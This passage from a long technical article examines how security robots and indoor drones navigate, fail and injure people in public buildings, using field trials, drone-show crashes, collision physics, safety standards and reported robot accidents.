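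- Zhang and colleagues report the share of trips with no collision, and Nukapotula and colleagues report collisions per run.
- The simulated pedestrians moved differently in the two studies, and Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows how much that matters.

Converting both results to distance shows how much the comparison depends on the measure. If the factory runs with 50 people were as long as the five missions, the robot hit someone about every 26 metres. The arena robot, with 21 people, had one trip with a collision for about every 12 metres travelled. The arena was 57 times as dense, but its collision rate per metre was only about twice as high. Neither figure would transfer to a mall. A supplier who quotes a maximum crowd density should also have to state the area, distance and type of pedestrian behaviour in the test.

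### Two hours on a Munich campus

Field tests avoid some of these difficulties. Samavi and colleagues ran SICNav on a 20-kilogram wheeled research robot at the Technical University of Munich, among people going about their day. An operator set each destination on a tablet or laptop, and a person took over when necessary. The robot was not a security robot and drove mostly outdoors, but the test is valuable because the researchers counted the takeovers, and security suppliers rarely publish such counts.

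| Area | Distance | Time | Takeovers | Distance per takeover | Time per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus paths and courtyards | 3.75 km | 57 min 26 s | 20 | 188 m | 2 min 52 s |
| Pavements beside roads | 2.02 km | 37 min 4 s | 27 | 75 m | 1 min 22 s |
| Indoors | 0.96 km | 17 min 39 s | 2 | 480 m | 8 min 50 s |
| Total | 6.73 km | about 1 h 52 min | 49 | 137 m | 2 min 17 s |

The indoor figures look much better than the others, but they are based on only two takeovers in less than 18 minutes. If takeovers occur at random, two are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every 130 metres to one every four kilometres. One every 130 metres would be no better than the average for the whole test. The indoor areas were also the quietest, with 2.5 people in view on average, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a building full of visitors. Even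 if the rate of one every 8 minutes 50 seconds were right, a robot driving for eight hours would need a person to take over about 54 times, which would limit how many robots one operator could look after.

Samavi and colleagues say the robot did poorly on the pavements because it could not detect steps going down and sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. They do not list a cause for each takeover.

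### Stairs, kerbs and a fountain

Many robots can notice chairs and people but miss a drop because of the way they represent the world. The Munich robot measures its surroundings with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Its software first deletes reflections from the ground, which would clutter the map, and then treats most of what remains, such as reflections from walls and table legs, as obstacles. A staircase going down leaves no such reflections, so it looks like open floor on the map.

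In July 2017 a Knightscope K5 patrolling an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC, went down some steps and into a fountain. The accident happened outdoors, and the robot may have detected the steps but slipped on the paving, for example. It still shows how serious a failure to detect steps can be. A robot that fails to detect a chair will probably bump into it and stop, but one that goes over an edge can't stop or come back, and it could hit anyone on the stairs below.

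Robots are commonly protected from falls in two ways. One is a sensor that points down at the floor ahead. A robot moving at one metre per second, with half a second to react and gentle braking, needs about a metre to stop, so the sensor must detect an edge from at least that far away, including on dark or shiny floors. The other is to mark stairs, escalators and platform edges on the map as forbidden. This works only if the robot locates itself accurately, because a one-metre error in its estimated position shifts the forbidden zone by a metre.

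### Corridors, furniture, glass and lifts

In many buildings, it is hard for a robot to keep track of its position. Matching sensor readings to a map works well in an irregular room, but a long, plain corridor has only two parallel walls to measure. The readings fit the map equally well at 10 metres along and at 20, so the robot has to rely on counting wheel turns. If that count drifts by 2 per cent, the robot's estimate will be a metre out after 50 metres, enough to report the wrong door. Identical, evenly spaced doors cause a related problem, because the readings may perfectly match a position one door too far along.

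*Hierarchical Building–Floor–Room Framework for Privacy-Preserving Autonomous Delivery in Large-Scale Buildings* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot designed for housing complexes. It lists corridors with few features, lift entrances and densely populated areas among the places that are difficult for the robot. The robot carries three lidars and a camera, and corrects its position whenever it recognises a visual marker, a distinctive part of the building or a place it has already visited. Security robots could use the same methods. Printed markers are cheap, but someone has to put them up and make sure they stay uncovered.

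Crowds block a robot's route and also make localisation worse, because people standing around the robot hide the walls it needs to match against its map. Moved furniture can also block the planned path and make the room look different from the map. One new display stand among many familiar walls will do little harm to localisation, but if a hotel rearranges its whole ballroom overnight, the robot may have almost nothing to match. Updating the map automatically helps, but risks recording temporary objects as permanent.

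Glass affects both obstacle detection and the robot's estimate of its position. Much of a laser pulse passes through a clear pane, so lidar may measure the distance to the wall behind a glass door and register the door as open space. A mirror reflects the pulse off other surfaces in the room, which can make a second room appear behind the wall in the lidar data. Sound-based sensors detect glass much better, and stickers at lidar height give the laser a surface to reflect off, but the robot still has to check each time whether a glass door is open.

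A robot's map records each door as open or shut, so a planned route can fail if any door on it has changed since. Most wheeled robots have no arm, so they can pass a closed door only if it opens automatically or the building's access system opens it for them. A single closed manual fire door therefore blocks a corridor for these robots, however good their route planning is.

Lifts combine nearly all of these problems. The robot must call the lift through the building's control system, wait, let people out and find room among those going in. Its wheels don't turn while it changes floors, and the cabin walls hide the building from its sensors. When the doors open, it may face a lobby identical to the one it left, so it needs a marker or a signal from the lift to identify the floor. Lifts are also slow. For planning purposes, Xu and colleagues give waiting for a lift and travelling one floor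 25 times the weight of moving to the next room. That figure is assumed rather than measured, but it suggests that a robot on the second floor may be a poor choice to answer an alarm on the third.

### The people who step aside

The collision figures from real buildings leave out the effort that people make to avoid the robot. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport and studied selected incidents second by second. The robots faced the same passengers, bags and queues that a security robot would.

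In one clip, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. The passengers stopped too, because they couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. Just as they began to walk round it a few seconds later, the robot started moving again, towards the mother and child, and she had to pull the child along to get past. Stopping had prevented a collision, but it had also made the robot an obstacle whose next movement the passengers couldn't predict.

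In another clip, a robot headed for a gap between two people queuing at a café. The queue parted to let it through, but the robot stayed still, turned its wheel back and forth, and then went round the end of the queue, where a third person had to move. Outside the toilets, a robot drove between a couple and their luggage, and they had to snatch the bags out of its path. At a gate, a robot was cleaning an empty floor when a plane began to unload. Within moments it was stuck behind a luggage trolley with passengers streaming past on both sides, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away.

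The robots mostly avoided collisions, Brown and colleagues describe the delays as short, and the airport considered the robots a success. The researchers chose clips that clearly showed the difficulties and did not set out to evaluate the robots, so nobody can derive a failure rate from the study. It does show that passengers are partly responsible for the low number of collisions. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the collision rate of the same ORCA software rose from zero to 26 per cent when pedestrians stopped giving way. Airport passengers nearly always give way, so a supplier's safety record makes the robot look better at avoiding collisions than it is.

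Some people can't make way for a robot. A wheelchair user may have no room to turn, a blind person may not know that the robot has stopped in front of them, and hospital staff pushing a bed need the robot to move first. Security robots are also harder to schedule around crowds than cleaning robots. The airport's cleaners prefer to run theirs at night, when the gates are quiet, but an alarm may sound just as passengers are leaving a plane. A trial in a public building should therefore count collisions, how often staff have to rescue the robot, and how often people have to stop, change direction or move their belongings per hundred metres it drives.

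## Why is it hard to fly a drone indoors?

A drone can fly over a luggage trolley or up a staircase that would stop a wheeled robot. But a wheeled robot that loses track of its position can stop and stay where it is until someone fetches it. A drone drifts unless its motors keep correcting it, so it needs a good estimate of its own movement many times a second for the whole flight. Satellite navigation limits the error in that estimate outdoors, but roofs and walls block or distort the signals, so an indoor drone usually relies on cameras and motion sensors.

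### Holding position without satellites

The motion sensors measure rotation and acceleration, often hundreds of times a second. Adding up the acceleration gives speed, and adding up the speed gives distance, but the errors add up too. The accelerometer also picks up gravity, which the software has to subtract, and for that it needs the drone's exact tilt. If the tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts a little of the gravity as sideways acceleration, about 0.17 metres per second squared. After t seconds the position is wrong by

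½ × 0.17 × t² metres,

which is 9 centimetres after one second, 2 metres after five and nearly 9 metres after ten.

Cameras limit this error by correcting the motion sensors' drift. The software picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as the corner of a doorway or a mark on the floor, and follows them from one image to the next. If points on the floor slide backwards, the drone is moving forwards. Its speed is its height multiplied by the angle (in radians) that the points directly below it move through each second. If the drone is 1.4 metres up and the floor shifts by 10 degrees a second, it is moving at about 0.24 metres per second. A 10 per cent error in the height causes a 10 per cent error in the speed. Fast turns blur the picture, so the software relies on the motion sensors during them.

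The remaining error in a drone's position estimate tends to grow with the distance flown. Ring's Drone Cam is 17 centimetres across at its widest, according to Cybernews, which leaves about 31 centimetres on each side in an 80-centimetre doorway. If its position estimate drifted by 1 per cent of the distance flown (an assumed figure, not one from Ring), the error would exceed that margin after about 31 metres. The planned path would then run into the door frame, although the drone's cameras may still detect the frame in time.

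Like a wheeled robot, the drone corrects the accumulated error in its estimated position by recognising places. The Drone Cam's owner first carries it through the house to record views that it can compare with later ones. A wrong match, for example between two identical doors, is worse than no match, because the drone may fly sideways to correct an error that does not exist.

### Darkness, smoke, glass and people

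In the dark, a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the picture when the drone moves. If a drone turns at 60 degrees a second and the exposure lasts a thirtieth of a second, the picture blurs by two degrees, or about 10 centimetres on a wall three metres away. The Drone Cam carries lights for this reason. They work best in small rooms, because a surface four metres away receives a sixteenth of the light that reaches one at one metre. In a dark airport hall, they might light only the floor.

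A drone that navigates by camera estimates its position by tracking fixed points in the image. Blank walls and polished floors have few such points, even in good light. Smoke hides them and reflects the drone's lights back into the camera. The software can also mistake the edges of drifting smoke for fixed points, which makes the position estimate less accurate. A drone sent to check a smoke alarm may therefore fly into the part of the building where its position estimate is worst.

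Glass and mirrors mislead cameras as well as lidar. As a drone moves, a lamp's reflection shifts in the camera image much as a real lamp behind the surface would. TechRadar's *Ring's Always Home Cam patrols your house while you're away* (2023) reported that an earlier version of Ring's drone had trouble detecting mirrors and windows. A drone that hits a glass door may fall, while a slow ground robot usually stays upright.

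Crowds cause a subtler error. The software normally assumes that most of the picture is building, so it discards points that move differently from most of the others. In a packed concourse, most of the points may be on people's clothes, and if everyone is walking the same way, the software can mistake their movement for the drone's own. A moving walkway could have the same effect. If the software treated a belt moving at 0.6 metres per second as stationary, a drone meant to hover would drift six metres in ten seconds.

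The Drone Cam would also struggle to get past people in a public building. Ring founder Jamie Siminoff told TechRadar (*'Let's take all the intelligence out'*) that it can get around one person but can't find another route around a group. It doesn't fly above people either. Tom's Guide's *The Ring Drone Cam is finally shipping* put its height at four to five feet, which is chest height for many adults and face height for many children.

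### Air near walls, ceilings and floors

A drone stays up by pushing air down, and indoors that air has nowhere to go. The air speed through the propellers in a steady hover is roughly

v = √(W / 2ρA),

where W is the drone's weight in newtons, ρ the density of air and A the total area the propellers sweep. For a 165-gram drone with four six-centimetre propellers (a guess at the Drone Cam's), v is about 8 metres per second.

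Close to the floor, the air pushed down by the propellers forms a cushion that adds lift. If the drone crosses the edge of a table, the cushion disappears from one side first and the drone tips. Near a ceiling, the propellers draw air through a narrow gap, which lowers the pressure above the drone and pulls it upwards. The pull gets stronger as the gap closes, so the controller has to react quickly. Beside a wall, the air curls back into the nearest propellers and the thrust becomes uneven. Flying down the middle of a corridor avoids most of these effects, but people also walk there.

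Ventilation and automatic doors create draughts inside buildings, and trains push air through underground stations. These draughts are usually weaker than outdoor wind, but a drone in a doorway has only centimetres of clearance, so even a weak draught can push it into the frame.

### Eight minutes in the air

According to Ring, the Drone Cam needs about an hour of charging for its eight minutes of flight, so one drone can be in the air for 8 minutes out of every 68, or 12 per cent of the time. Over a ten-hour night it can fly for about 70 minutes, while Ring's wheeled Rover can drive for four hours. Keeping one drone in the air all night would take nine drones. Unlike the Rover, the Drone Cam turns its camera off in its dock, so it records nothing for the other 88 per cent of the night.

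The drone may not have enough charge to respond to a second alarm soon after the first. Engadget's *Amazon finally launches the $250 Ring Drone Cam* reported that the drone needs eight minutes of charging for each minute of flight. If it uses its whole battery and another sensor trips ten minutes later, it can fly for only 75 seconds. An intruder could exploit this by setting off an alarm and waiting for the drone to run down its battery.

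A bigger battery lengthens flight time, but the drone needs more power to carry the extra weight. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover is proportional to the drone's total weight raised to the power of 1.5. If the battery makes up a third of the weight, doubling its size makes the drone a third heavier and raises the power it needs by 54 per cent, so flight time increases by only 30 per cent.

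Ring ran into this problem during development. According to Engadget, its engineers wanted more sensors and computing power, which required bigger batteries. The heavier drone had to work its propellers harder, so Ring enlarged the guards around them for safety, but the larger guards restricted the airflow. Siminoff said that solving these problems on board would probably have pushed the price above $5,000. Ring instead moved most of the navigation to remote computers, which made the drone light and cheap but dependent on Wi-Fi.

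These figures come from Ring and from press demonstrations. Ring has set the first deliveries for 27 January 2027, but gave no expected date for US authorisation when it announced the drone, according to Infobae's *Amazon llevará al mercado el dron de Ring para vigilar una casa* (2026). Nothing in the announced specification suggests that the drone could patrol a public building during opening hours.

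### A police drone that carries its own navigation

Skydio, an American manufacturer, chose the more expensive approach for the R10, a drone for police officers searching buildings. Its *Release Date May 6, 2026* (2026) describes onboard software for confined spaces without satellite navigation. The drone's price of $5,995, reported in Digital Camera World's *Skydio*, is close to Siminoff's estimate for a drone that navigates by itself. The encyclopaedia entry *Skydio R10* lists a weight of 0.77 kilograms, nearly five times that of the Drone Cam, and a flight time of 20 minutes, which comes from the manufacturer.

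The R10 can also land and keep sending video for up to three hours, according to the same entry. An officer could fly it to a junction between two corridors and leave it filming from the floor. This uses much less battery than hovering, but the view from floor level is poor and somebody could pick the drone up. Landing also allows it to pick up sound, since Skydio's *FAQs about R10* says the microphone works in this mode.

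*From overwatch to entry* (Charlton) uses a search after a burglar alarm as an illustration. An officer launches the R10 drone at a shop with a shattered door, and a pilot at the police station takes control. The pilot flies it down the aisles and notices someone leaving at the back, and officers make an arrest. Skydio paid for the article, so the example shows how the company wants police to use the drone but is not evidence that it works. The shop's open aisles also make the search easier. A drone without an arm cannot search behind closed doors, and video of an apparently empty room does not rule out a person in a cupboard.

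Skydio claims that the R10 can avoid obstacles in complete darkness and retrace its path automatically. Digital Camera World's independent report is based on a launch presentation, not a test. The magazine also mentions a mode that turns the drone the right way up after it lands upside down, which suggests Skydio expects some rough landings. Before relying on the R10, a police force would need to know how often it crashes or needs rescuing per hundred searches, with separate figures for dark, smoky and glass-walled buildings.

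### When the radio link fails

Every wall weakens a radio signal, and thick concrete or metal can block most of it. In open space, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so a wall that absorbs 90 per cent of the power weakens the signal as much as moving the transmitter about three times as far away, and two such walls are equivalent to moving it ten times as far. People also absorb some of the signal, and their phones take up capacity on the same Wi-Fi channels. A drone flying down a corridor may have to switch between access points several times, and a power cut during an alarm can shut them all down. Skydio's R10 also has a mobile-phone connection, which the company says gives it "limitless range", but phone signals are often weak in basements and lift lobbies.

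A drone's response to losing its connection depends on how well it can navigate without it. Skydio's onboard software should still be able to avoid obstacles. The Drone Cam can do far less on its own. TechRadar lists landing among its few built-in skills, and Tom's Guide says it lands immediately if it loses its connection. Engadget says it lands or returns to its dock when it loses Wi-Fi or runs low on charge. Both accounts could be right if it returns when the battery is low and lands when the connection fails, because finding the way back would normally require the remote computers.

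*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) divides a safe emergency landing into finding possible sites, choosing the least dangerous one and flying there. Tom's Guide advises owners to keep the Drone Cam's route clear of delicate objects, which suggests that a disconnected drone comes down roughly where it is. That is reasonable in an empty living room, but in a hospital corridor the drone could land on a patient or in front of someone pushing a bed.

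A drone has no default as safe as a wheeled robot's stop.

| Response | What the drone needs | How it can go wrong around people |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Charge, working motors and a good position estimate | It drifts into someone, or its battery runs out |
| Return | All of these, plus a clear route | Someone has shut a door or a crowd has filled the corridor |
| Land | A controlled descent and clear floor | Someone is underneath or walks there |
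| Cut the motors | Nothing | It falls wherever it happens to be |

The fault that triggers a drone's automatic safety response can also disable something that response needs. For example, at an outdoor show in Durham, England, on 29 March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed out of its permitted area, its motors cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge. The UK's air accident investigators, the AAIB, report that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's position and height estimates. The organisers had kept a 60-metre strip clear around the flying area, but the drone landed 50 metres beyond that strip. Indoors, walls and a ceiling would have contained the drone better than its software did, but people would have been much closer to it.

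### Eighty-nine drones in Sydney

A light show over Sydney's Cockle Bay lost 89 drones on 25 May 2026. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reported that 83 fell into the water and six came down on a boardwalk. The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in radio conditions after take-off that made some drones' position estimates inaccurate.

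Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* carries Skymagic's account, which includes three of the responses in the table. The affected drones began automatic emergency landings. The pilots then ordered the fleet to hover while they assessed the problem, and later sent the unaffected drones home. Hovering and returning appear to have worked for most of the fleet, but the drones that landed over the harbour were lost. A worker nearby heard some drones smash onto the concrete.

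Nobody was hurt, and Skymagic said no drone left the safety boundary (Australian Aviation, *Earth-Bound*). That boundary probably protected the spectators more than the emergency landings did. A mall or station could provide the same protection only by keeping people off the floor below the drone. Boundaries can also be misplaced, as at a 2024 show in Orlando where a drone seriously injured a child. *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (Fox 35 Orlando, 2026) reported that the flight area was 59 feet out of place and closer to the spectators.

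Skymagic said it had tested the drones, rehearsed the show and completed its pre-flight checks. These steps did not prevent the accident once radio conditions changed in the air, and a public building's radio conditions change every time it fills with people. The comparison is limited because show drones generally use satellite navigation, and a camera-guided indoor drone would not fail in exactly the same way. The cause is also provisional, because the Australian Transport Safety Bureau was still collecting evidence when it classed the accident partly as a data-link problem in ATSB (2026). It expected to finish by the end of 2026.

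An earlier Australian accident shows that hovering can fail too, because a drone can't hold its position when its motors can't overcome the wind. In Melbourne in July 2023, the wind reached twice the drones' limit of 8 metres per second. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* found that the swarm automatically set off for the show area even though the pilot could see that several drones were out of position. The pilot ordered the drones to hold, but 427 of the 500 ended up in the harbour, according to DroneXL (2025).

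### A police drone falls in Brooklyn

One evening in June 2026, a New York police drone fell near the entrance to a World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn, and its battery caught fire on the pavement. Nobody was hurt, and Brooklyn Eagle reported that the fan zone stayed open until its normal closing time. The drone was a Skydio X10, an outdoor model. The cause of the crash remains unknown. Police said the drone had malfunctioned, while Skydio said the available flight logs showed no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the accident, according to sUAS News' *Drone as first responder* (2026).

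Another of the department's X10s had caught fire on a police station roof in May 2025. DroneXL (2025) reported that Skydio traced that fire to a battery connector and called it the first such failure a customer had experienced in hundreds of thousands of flights. New York's police recorded 2,595 drone operations in the first three months of 2026, or about 10,400 a year at that rate. If each operation was one flight and a serious battery failure occurred once in 200,000 flights, the city should see one about every 19 years, but it had two fires in just over a year. The fires may have had different causes, and the impact may have ignited the battery in Brooklyn, so they don't establish a failure rate. Still, they make it unwise to use a worldwide rate for one fault to estimate the risk of a drone falling for any reason.

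A drone that loses all power will fall, and neither a communications link nor a human supervisor can prevent it. The Drone Cam flies at a height of about 1.4 metres, so it would reach the floor in about half a second. A battery fire could also fill a corridor with smoke and force an evacuation.

A supplier needs about 3,000 flights without a crash to show that a drone crashes less than once in 1,000 flights, by the same rule of thumb that applies to short robot trials. One Drone Cam making eight full-length flights a night would take just over a year to make that many.

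## What happens when a machine hits someone?

A security robot that drives among people for long enough will eventually touch one of them, even if it navigates well. How badly it hurts them depends on the robot's speed, the part of the body it strikes, and whether the person has room to move. The robot's weight also matters, but far more in some collisions than in others.

### Energy and stopping distance

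According to KSAT, the K5 that San Antonio's airport tried weighs 420 pounds, or about 190 kilograms. Assume it patrols at three miles an hour (1.34 metres per second), the walking pace that Axios reported for the Cobalt robot. Its kinetic energy is then

½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 190 × 1.34² ≈ 171 joules,

about the same as that of a 75-kilogram adult at a slow jog.

The robot travels some distance before its brakes act and some more while they slow it down:

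stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

The table assumes a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking, at one metre per second squared.

| Speed | Kinetic energy | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 m/s (walking pace) | 171 J | 0.67 m | 0.90 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.67 m/s | 43 J | 0.34 m | 0.22 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 9 J | 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |

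Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy by three-quarters and its stopping distance by almost two-thirds. Braking twice as hard would stop a robot moving at walking pace in 1.1 metres, but a tall robot can tip over if it brakes too hard.

These distances are only enough if the person stands still. A child running towards the robot at two metres per second covers 3.7 metres in the 1.8 seconds the robot needs to stop. The robot would have to react while the child was more than five metres away, and in a busy mall there would probably be other people between them. Even if the robot stopped in time, the child could still run into it.

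### Why a wall, a foot or a fall can matter more than energy

A person who is free to move absorbs only part of the robot's energy. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the standard model of such a collision, which treats the robot and the person as two weights with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. It compresses until both weights are moving at the same speed, and at that moment it holds

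½ × (M × m) ÷ (M + m) × v²

joules, where M is the robot's mass, m the person's, and v the speed at which they meet. For a ten-kilogram toddler and the K5 at walking pace, this is 8.5 joules, a twentieth of the robot's energy. For a 75-kilogram adult it is 48 joules. The toddler absorbs less because the robot quickly pushes such a light body up to 95 per cent of its own speed. Treating the whole body as one block is crude, because a head or a leg partly moves by itself, but the model shows what matters.

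Halving the K5's weight would reduce the energy of the 8.5-joule impact on the toddler by only about 5 per cent, while halving its speed would reduce it by 75 per cent.

The robot's weight matters much more if there is a wall behind the toddler. The robot can no longer push the child along, so the child, the wall and the robot's casing absorb all 171 joules, 20 times as much as before. The motors may also keep pushing until the robot detects the contact.

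A robot's wheel can injure a foot even when the robot is barely moving. If the K5's weight rests evenly on four wheels, each wheel presses down with about 470 newtons, the weight of 47 kilograms. Stopping, normally the safest thing a robot can do, would leave the wheel on the foot. Limits for factory robots are also stricter for sustained pressure. Zanella and colleagues explain that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second as in a longer one.

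A fall can also do more harm than the collision that caused it. A toddler's head that drops 70 centimetres hits the floor at about 3.7 metres per second, nearly three times the robot's speed. Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard studied this danger in crash tests with dummies. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) summarises their tests, which covered service robots and small personal vehicles. Above a threshold speed, a collision could cause several serious injuries, and the analysis also predicted severe head injuries when the person then fell.

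Paez-Granados and Billard suggested either covering the machine with absorbent material or reducing its speed at impact. Padding softens the collision but not a fall to the floor afterwards, so the lower speed is probably the better protection in a building with many frail visitors. A robot's shape also matters, because the front of a waist-high machine that would hit an adult's thigh can hit a small child's face.

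### Falling drones and spinning blades

The same collision model makes light drones look more dangerous than their weight suggests. Skydio's R10 weighs 0.77 kilograms, about 250 times less than the K5. If it lost power and fell 2.5 metres onto someone's head, it would hit at seven metres per second with 19 joules of energy. A head weighs around 4.5 kilograms, much more than the drone, so it would hardly move, and about 16 joules would go into the impact. That is almost twice what the toddler absorbs from the K5 in the open. The drone's frame would absorb some of the energy by bending or breaking, but a motor or a corner could concentrate the rest on a small patch of skull. Ring's 165-gram Drone Cam, falling from its normal height of 1.4 metres, would have only 2.3 joules.

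Propellers injure people differently, because their thin edges concentrate a small force into a high pressure. Five newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, is harmless when spread over a square centimetre of fingertip. On a blade edge one centimetre long and a fifth of a millimetre wide, the same force produces 50 times the pressure, and the blade is moving fast enough to slice. Guards reduce this risk if their gaps are too small for a child's finger, but they restrict airflow, as Ring found.

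The US Federal Aviation Administration limits how severely a drone that routinely flies over people outdoors may injure someone, and it bars most such drones from having exposed blades that could cut skin. These limits don't apply to drones inside a mall, because the agency regulates outdoor airspace. The building's owner would have to write them into the contract.

### Limits based on healthy adults

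ISO/TS 15066 gives maximum forces and pressures for each part of the body. Engineers can convert them into a speed limit with the spring model. Tissue of stiffness k that can tolerate a force F can store F² ÷ 2k joules, so the robot must move slowly enough to transfer no more energy than that. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) copied these limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations.

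The force limits come partly from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Those limits suit a factory, where the people near a robot are adults of working age who have been told about the danger. A mall also has toddlers, people with brittle bones and people who have never seen a robot. The experiment measured slow, steady pressure, so it can't show how hard somebody will hit the floor after a robot knocks them over.

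Injury experiments have a different bias. According to Hamad and colleagues, most impact studies used the cadavers of older people, which makes estimates of injury risk very uncertain. Neither kind of research is a good basis for deciding how hard a robot may bump a young child.

Another standard, ISO 13482, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) found that no safety standard in Germany applies to everyday encounters between robots and the public. They used the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and consider it a possible basis for judging robots in public places. Because a security robot is not a personal care robot, a supplier that claims to meet ISO 13482 should say which requirements it tested and whether its tests took children into account.

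Engineers also distinguish safety functions from features that usually prevent collisions. A safety function is a complete chain of parts, such as a bumper, the electronics that read it and the brakes, rated by how rarely it fails dangerously. The required rating depends on how serious the injury could be, how long people are exposed to the danger and whether they could get out of the way. A camera that steers a robot around people may not be part of a safety function. A buyer should therefore ask which sensors can still stop the robot if the navigation software fails.

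### What three German robots failed to detect

Memmesheimer and colleagues tested three service robots: a cleaning robot for parks, a sweeper for a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station, and a talking robot in a library. None was a security robot, but security robots might work in places like the underpass. The library robot stayed attached to its charger, so the researchers ran no collision tests on it.

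For the park robot, safety experts built test objects that existing standards lacked. Two represented a five-year-old child, one standing and one squatting. A two-centimetre pipe stood in for a hiking pole, and a thin chrome pipe for the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected the objects in most tests but missed the chrome leg, which is so thin and shiny that even safety laser scanners have difficulty detecting it. Shopping malls have many similar objects, such as clothes rails, trolley frames and the legs of café chairs.

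If a robot fails to detect the leg of a grill and knocks the grill over, hot coals may scatter and hurt someone the robot never touches. An article from China's People's Daily, *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), describes a similar accident at a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, when a robot drove into a glass panel and a piece of the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. A test that measures only the force of the robot's bumper would miss this danger.

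The camera on the park robot was not part of a safety function, so the bumper had to be reliable. The researchers drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 metres per second, its speed when driving itself. They noted that it went faster under teleoperation and then exceeded the acceptable impact force. An operator who takes over because a robot is stuck among people could therefore make a collision more harmful than if the robot had been driving itself. To protect the public, the robot should enforce a speed limit in every mode, whatever the operator commands.

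The underpass sweeper passed its tests. Its certified laser scanner detected people-shaped objects, including the standard black cylinder, and the robot stopped in time. It also stopped at the top of a staircase. The black cylinder is a demanding test because dark cloth reflects very little laser light. One standard for safety scanners requires them to detect a material that reflects only 1.8 per cent of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers.

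The sweeper's normal route also left a gap of about 60 centimetres between the robot and a wall whenever it turned round. A person in that gap would be close to being trapped, which is when a robot's weight matters most. The park robot sometimes turned so abruptly that people had to get out of its way quickly. A straight-line braking test does not assess either of these movements.

Each of these tests lasted one day. Memmesheimer and colleagues stopped testing safety before the robots operated among the public, because nobody had changed the machines. They acknowledge struggling to test anything beyond obstacles and stairs. The sweeper's passes show that it can stop for the objects in the test, but not how often it would fail to stop in a year of use.

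### Two accounts of a toddler's fall

In July 2016 a 16-month-old boy collided with a K5 patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, and was left with a nasty bruise. His mother said that he bumped into the robot without noticing it, and that it kept going and ran over his foot (Gizmodo, *shopping centre suspends security robot after it clobbered a toddler*, 2016).

Knightscope gave a different account, based on video from the robot. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said the boy ran towards the K5, which veered away and stopped. He then looked back at his parents, ran into the robot and fell. Knightscope apologised and called it a freak accident, and the mall kept its robots docked while it investigated.

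The two accounts differ on whether the K5 moved after the boy touched it. Both could be partly right if it stopped and then started again while he was on the floor. The video may not settle this, because a camera pointed out over a mall can easily miss a foot beside a wheel. A timestamped record of the wheels' speed would be much better evidence, but the public has only the company's description of the video.

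If Knightscope's version is correct, the K5 behaved roughly as a good robot should, and a toddler still ended up on the floor. Zanella and colleagues ask how a stationary robot can remain safe when somebody runs into it. It can't do much at that moment, but its designers can give it soft, rounded sides and wheels that a small foot can't get under, and the mall can keep it away from places where children run.

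### Accidents with a person at the controls

Many of the other recent collisions reported in the press happened in China and involved machines that entertain, serve food or guide shoppers, rather than security robots. Some of these machines are similar in size to security robots and work in the same kinds of building. A person was controlling the machine in several of the collisions.

In November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a show at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). A museum manager said the operator, a full-time employee of a technology company, was still in training. In Urumqi on 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach while the attraction's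 manager was operating it. 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) reported that video of the incident showed no cordon and nobody keeping order.

The Shenzhen robot hit the glass because an employee pressed the forward button instead of reverse. Its manufacturer said the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors and that the employee didn't press stop in time. Pressing the wrong button is a common kind of mistake, and with the sensors off, only a quick press of the stop button could have prevented the collision.

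In Wuhan in June 2026, a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl on the forehead outside a robot shop as she crouched to play with it. Her family told reporters that another child had been steering it and that staff had given no warning. The shop said its employees normally stay beside any child who is driving and remind children to keep back. It didn't know exactly what had happened but promised to put up a fence.

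A barrier doesn't protect people who cross it if the operator can't stop the machine quickly. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a mall in Linyi. Staff had put up a cordon and warned people several times, but some children crossed it to touch the robots, and one robot's leg struck a boy during a martial arts routine. 胡 (2026) reported in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* that, according to an employee of the rental company, the robots could not promptly interrupt a routine once they had received the command. The staff supervising the robots could see the danger but had no quick way to stop the routine. A buyer of a security robot could test for this problem by having an operator press stop during every kind of movement and measuring how far the robot still travels. If the operator works in another building, the test should include the delay in the radio link, because half a second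 of extra delay adds 67 centimetres at walking pace.

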